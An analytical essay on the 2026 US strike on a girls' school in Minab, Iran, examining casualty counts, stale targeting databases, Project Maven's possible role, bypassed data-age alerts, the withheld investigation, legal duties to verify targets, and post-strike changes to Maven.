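|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, later in March | 168 | Not separated |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156, including a fetus | 120 students |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The last two counts are the most reliable. The prosecutor lowered the total even though Iran was using 168 in its propaganda, and Airwars (2026) identified all 157 people by name. Airwars also gives a stricter minimum of 152, which leaves out people whom only the prosecutor had reported. CNN quoted a state media count of 168 children and 14 adults, but the prosecutor described 168 as the earlier figure for all the dead. At least 95 people were wounded.

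### The pace of the war

The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. US Central Command had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and Israel had hit 3,400. If O'Connor's totals include only targets hit by US forces, the pace fell from more than 1,000 on the first day to roughly 400 a day afterwards. Reviewing 400 targets for half an hour each would take 200 person-hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts.

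The first day was much busier, but the checks for it could have been done earlier, so the time scarcity at Minab was induced. The United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades, its forces and Israel's had spent thousands of hours building target lists, and they chose when to start. Hitting many sites before the enemy can react is a good military reason to launch 1,000 strikes together, but it doesn't justify leaving a fixed building unchecked in the weeks before.

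Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Hitting 13,000 targets in a month did not win the war, though one war can't establish that fast targeting is useless.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the naval base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers disappeared, and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Several newsrooms checked these changes against the images, so this part of the account is well established.

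Most of the other details come from unnamed officials. Barnes and colleagues' sources said that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. One of the Washington Post's sources said that officials had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether planners had confused the two. So it isn't certain what kind of military site planners thought the building was.

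The DIA's database assigns each site a number and an agency that must keep its entry up to date. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person familiar with the process. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries, and Iran's navy had not been a priority.

An analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, in which the analyst had identified the building as a school. That finding should have taken the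 building off the target list, but the people developing targets did not know about it. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target after 2019.

The satellite images that the targeteers used were reportedly seven years old. But an image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrances and probably the sports field. Unless the images were too poor to show these things, their age can't be the whole explanation, and someone must also have failed to look closely or to compare the image with an older one.

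### Maven's part

Maven could have passed on the original error but can't have caused it, because the fence was up by 2016 and Project Maven began in 2017. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance. But Barnes and colleagues' sources said that officers at Central Command created the school's coordinates from the DIA's data. A former senior defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list. So if Maven handled the school at all, it was probably as a target that people had already entered, not one that the software had found. No published evidence settles this or shows how high the school ranked.

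Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raises the possibility that software that took in old target codes without checking them gave those codes "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible, since coordinates can be exact to the metre even when someone has misidentified the building, and a place on a ranked list may look like the result of a fresh assessment. But it remains a hypothesis about Minab, because nobody has published what the reviewers saw on their screens.

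### The review before launch

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that human reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike and, if they had noticed anything odd, would have asked for computer vision software to compare images of the site. This describes the usual practice but doesn't establish what happened at Minab. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the speed and scale of the operation.

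The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip the vetting on the first day of a campaign. Even if the agencies could not vet every target, a building whose file was based on old data was a good candidate for vetting.

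The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. CNN's sources made this allegation in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency". The warnings were part of the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

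If this is true, the people in charge had formal authority and a reason to doubt the file, but went ahead anyway. Better software alone would not have prevented that. An alert about old data is also less useful if most targets have one. If 600 of 1,000 targets had the same warning, an officer could not have used it to tell which one was a school. The commanders could still have postponed strikes on the fixed targets with the oldest files and checked those files over the following days.

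| Sign of the error | Available from | Could a final reviewer have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fence, public entrances, play areas | 2013–2017 | Yes, with good images and time to compare them |
| Analyst's note | 2019 | Probably not, since the tool had no link to the target database |
| School website and business listing | Years before the strike | Yes, by searching the internet |
| Alert that the intelligence was old | Before the strike | Yes, according to CNN's sources, though it concerned the data's age |

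The school's website was easy to find, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes. At five minutes per target, searching the internet for all 1,000 targets would take 83 person-hours, or one working day for 11 people. Such a search would probably have found this mistake, though not every mistake on the list.

A three-star commander usually approves such targets after legal advisers review them. It isn't publicly known who approved the school as a target. Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the DIA's outdated classification would not have discovered the error. Several people could therefore have approved the target in good faith without independently checking it, because each relied on the same entry.

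### The unreleased investigation

According to Cohen, the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week of the strike, and the results indicated that American forces had hit the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One US official defended this, saying an independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. But CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes and might have used the findings to avoid similar mistakes.

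The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that top officials intended to withhold the investigation's report until after the 3 November elections. By comparison, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

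### Human error or too much trust in AI?

Albergotti's sources in March, former military officers and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the error on the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists. Albergotti wrote that AI was unlikely to make this error and might have caught it, since the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than to check fixed ones. The officials who spoke to Barnes and colleagues also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

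In September, Bloomberg described the findings of an internal Pentagon investigation. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), lists them as outdated intelligence, satellite images that were not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both include stale intelligence. Albergotti's explains how a false entry survived for years, and Bloomberg's adds a reason why nobody caught it at the final stage. Bloomberg's later account deserves more weight because investigators had interviewed the people involved, while some of Albergotti's sources were describing how the process normally works.

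Excessive trust in AI is still the least certain of Bloomberg's three causes. To establish it, investigators would have to show that someone skipped a check because of what the software displayed. CNN's sources instead say that the platform produced a correct warning and that commanders overrode it because they were in a hurry. Overriding a warning isn't automation bias, although the same headquarters could also have trusted Maven's ranking too much.

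Staff cuts may also have contributed. Defense Secretary Hegseth had shrunk the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that Congress ordered in 2022. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists. An entry for the school on such a list would have given planners another chance to notice the conflict. But Bryant also said that the list was already known to be out of date, so the cuts did not cause the original problem. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

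Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI is part of a larger targeting system. The evidence supports this. Most of the failures happened between parts of the system. For example, a tool and a database were not connected, and either of two offices could have been responsible for the same entry. A test of Maven's image recognition would have missed all of these failures. But the reported decision to bypass the alerts was an individual choice, and a systemic explanation shouldn't hide it.

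### The duty to verify

Just Security separates three legal questions. Attacking a building that is in fact civilian breaks the rule of distinction, though the United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military to be sufficient. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target is a separate violation under the rule in Article 57. A war crime generally requires intent, and a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that.

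The case is strongest on verification, because the building could not move, its change of use was visible from above, and the planners had time to check it before the war. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran: US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026), concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Lawfare adds that failing to maintain no-strike lists could itself put the United States in violation.

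Holding one person responsible is harder. An officer who received the file from the DIA could argue that checking the agency's work was someone else's job. According to an analysis in Just Security, a prosecution for dereliction of duty under American military law would be more realistic than one for a war crime, because dereliction requires only negligence. That analysis predates CNN's report about the alerts. A commander who bypassed a warning that the data was old would find it harder to claim to have done everything feasible. But the warning did not identify the building as a school, so it is much weaker evidence that anyone meant to attack civilians.

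The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and several UN special rapporteurs called for an independent investigation. Their case is now stronger because the command that planned the strikes also controls the report on them.

### Central Command's changes and more AI checks

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and planners must follow stricter procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

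The main argument for this remedy is that people missed information that was available. Software can compare thousands of entries with maps, websites and recent images without fatigue. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and the software flags 9 of them together with 50 targets that are fine. At half an hour per target, analysts would need about 30 hours to review the flagged targets and 500 hours to review them all. These comparisons also make alerts more useful than a general warning about old data, because "a school has a website at this address" gives an officer something specific to check.

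But analysts may treat a target without a flag as safe. Suppose reviewers used to catch 5 of 10 errors on their own, and now read only the flagged files. If the software flags 4 of the 10, wrong strikes rise from 5 to 6 even if the reviewers handle every flag perfectly. Central Command could test this by planting old entries for buildings that have since become schools or clinics and counting how many get through.

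Public sources have their own weaknesses. Some schools have no website, and Iran shut down its internet on the first day of the war, so online information about many places stopped changing just as people began to move. An enemy could also create a false listing to protect a base. A person should therefore look more closely at a flagged target, rather than have the flag remove it automatically.

More checks will also do little if commanders can dismiss them as easily as they reportedly dismissed the alerts in February. A better rule would delay a strike on any fixed target with an unresolved flag until a named officer writes down why the strike can't wait. This would postpone some valid strikes on a busy first day, but a target such as a naval base can usually be struck the next day.

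The most important gap is that Maven can't correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. An analyst may discover that a building is a school and remove it from today's list, but leave the old classification in place for the next planner. That would repeat what happened to the note in 2019. Resolving the flag has to include correcting the entry, and one office has to be responsible for it.
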